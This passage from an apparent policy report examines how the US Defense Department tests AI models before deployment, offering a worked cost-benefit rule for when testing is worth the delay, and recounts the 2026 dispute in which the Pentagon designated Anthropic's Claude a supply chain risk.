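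CDAO's staff for responsible AI is also small. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That month, the department reported to GAO 378 uses of AI. The posts cover oversight of responsible use in general, not only testing, but three people could not review that many systems in any depth.

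Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon is deploying AI faster than it can evaluate it. They support removing many of the old barriers but think the department has not built enough testing capacity to replace them. They write that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects and by August had not said how those projects were doing.

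Commanders already use language models in combat. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven software, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day of its campaign against Iran. They worry that operators will defer to recommendations that sound precise. They also argue that hurried testing could slow adoption, because operators who don't know how a model fails may stop using it. Similarly, the department argued in its 2022 policy on responsible AI that trust would reduce hesitation and so speed up adoption, according to GAO.

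Two of their points are weaker. Their error rates for frontier models, 27 to 85 percent on short factual questions, come from an April 2025 benchmark of models that are now old. NSPM-11 assigns the risk strategy and the test methods to named officials, although they write that it makes nobody responsible for assurance. The 30-day deployment target, which they attribute to the memo, comes from Hegseth's January strategy. They are right that the memo provides no money for assurance work.

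Hegseth answers this kind of criticism in his memo, which directs the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as intended. An enemy may already be using a better model, while a unit waiting for a new model to be tested keeps using the old one. If the old model misses more threats, the delay can also lead to deaths.

Both risks are real, and which is larger depends on the use. Suppose testing takes t days and c hours of staff time, and the new version would save b hours of work a day. Let p be the chance that it has a serious fault the test would catch, and L the hours that fault would cost. Ignoring everything except hours, testing before release is worthwhile if

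pL > tb + c.

Suppose a new port assistant would save 20 hours a day, and testing it takes ten days and 177 staff hours. The delay loses 200 hours of savings, so testing uses up 377 hours in total. A fault that sent a crew of 100 after the wrong ship for 100 hours would waste 10,000 hours. If such a fault has a 5 percent chance of happening, testing saves 500 hours on average and is worth the delay. For a tool that drafts routine emails, the worst likely fault might waste 500 hours. At the same 5 percent chance, testing would save only 25 hours on average, so the office should release the tool and watch for problems.

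Estimating p and L is the hard part. An office can't estimate well how likely a fault is in an untested model, and hours are a poor measure of harm when people could die. The memo's general claim is still not enough to decide whether to skip a particular test. Under a rule that based the amount of testing on the possible harm, the department could move fast on email tools without moving as fast on targeting tools.

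DIU argues that MYSTIC DEPOT's standing harness would let testing keep pace with new models. In the invented timetable, connecting the model, attacking it and installing it take 68 of the 177 hours, and offices with similar needs could share that work. If ten offices each tested a new model separately, they would need 1,770 hours. Sharing one harness and one installation would cut that by about a third, to 1,158. Testing 24 new models a year would then take about 14 full-time staff instead of 21.

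The remaining work is specific to each mission, and most of it requires people who know the job. A shared harness would therefore make fast deployment safer only if the offices also had the staff to grade answers and run team tests. Without those staff, the department could get a security score within a week and mistake it for evidence that the model can do the work. A fault in the shared harness would also affect every office at once.

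### Changing suppliers: the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon had to replace a major AI supplier in 2026, for reasons unrelated to test scores. Anthropic wanted its contracts to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department said it must be able to use the software it buys for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January memo ordered standard language to that effect added to every contract for AI services within 180 days.

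Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

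In May, the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The 180 days ended on 2 September. Vincent reports that on 10 September about a tenth of the work still had to move, and that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month.

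On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Two judges found that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk, and one dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

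An office making such a change needs to know what its new model does worse as well as what it does better. Suppose the port assistant got 156 of its 200 cases right (78 percent) with the old model and gets 160 right (80 percent) with the new one, but its score on the 50 cases in which sources conflict fell from 37 to 29. The office could tell analysts to check summaries of conflicting sources more carefully, and run more cases of that kind to see whether the drop is real.

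The office can make this comparison only if it tested the old model before losing access. Once the supplier has gone, the office can rescore stored answers, but it can't test the model on new cases or with a different scaffold. If the harness were used to test every model in use, including those an agency is happy with, the office would have the record it needs without having to foresee a dispute.

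Test scores would not have settled the disagreement with Anthropic. Testers can count how often a model refuses military tasks, but a model may perform a task that its supplier's contract forbids. A supplier can also accept every lawful use and still sell a model that refuses many of them. Officials therefore have to check the contract terms separately, preferably before 177 hours of testing, because the terms may rule out buying the model.

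NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", but a waiver would not necessarily lift a separate supply chain order. Testing an excluded model alongside its replacements could confirm Michael's view that the new models serve users better, or show how much less accurate they are.
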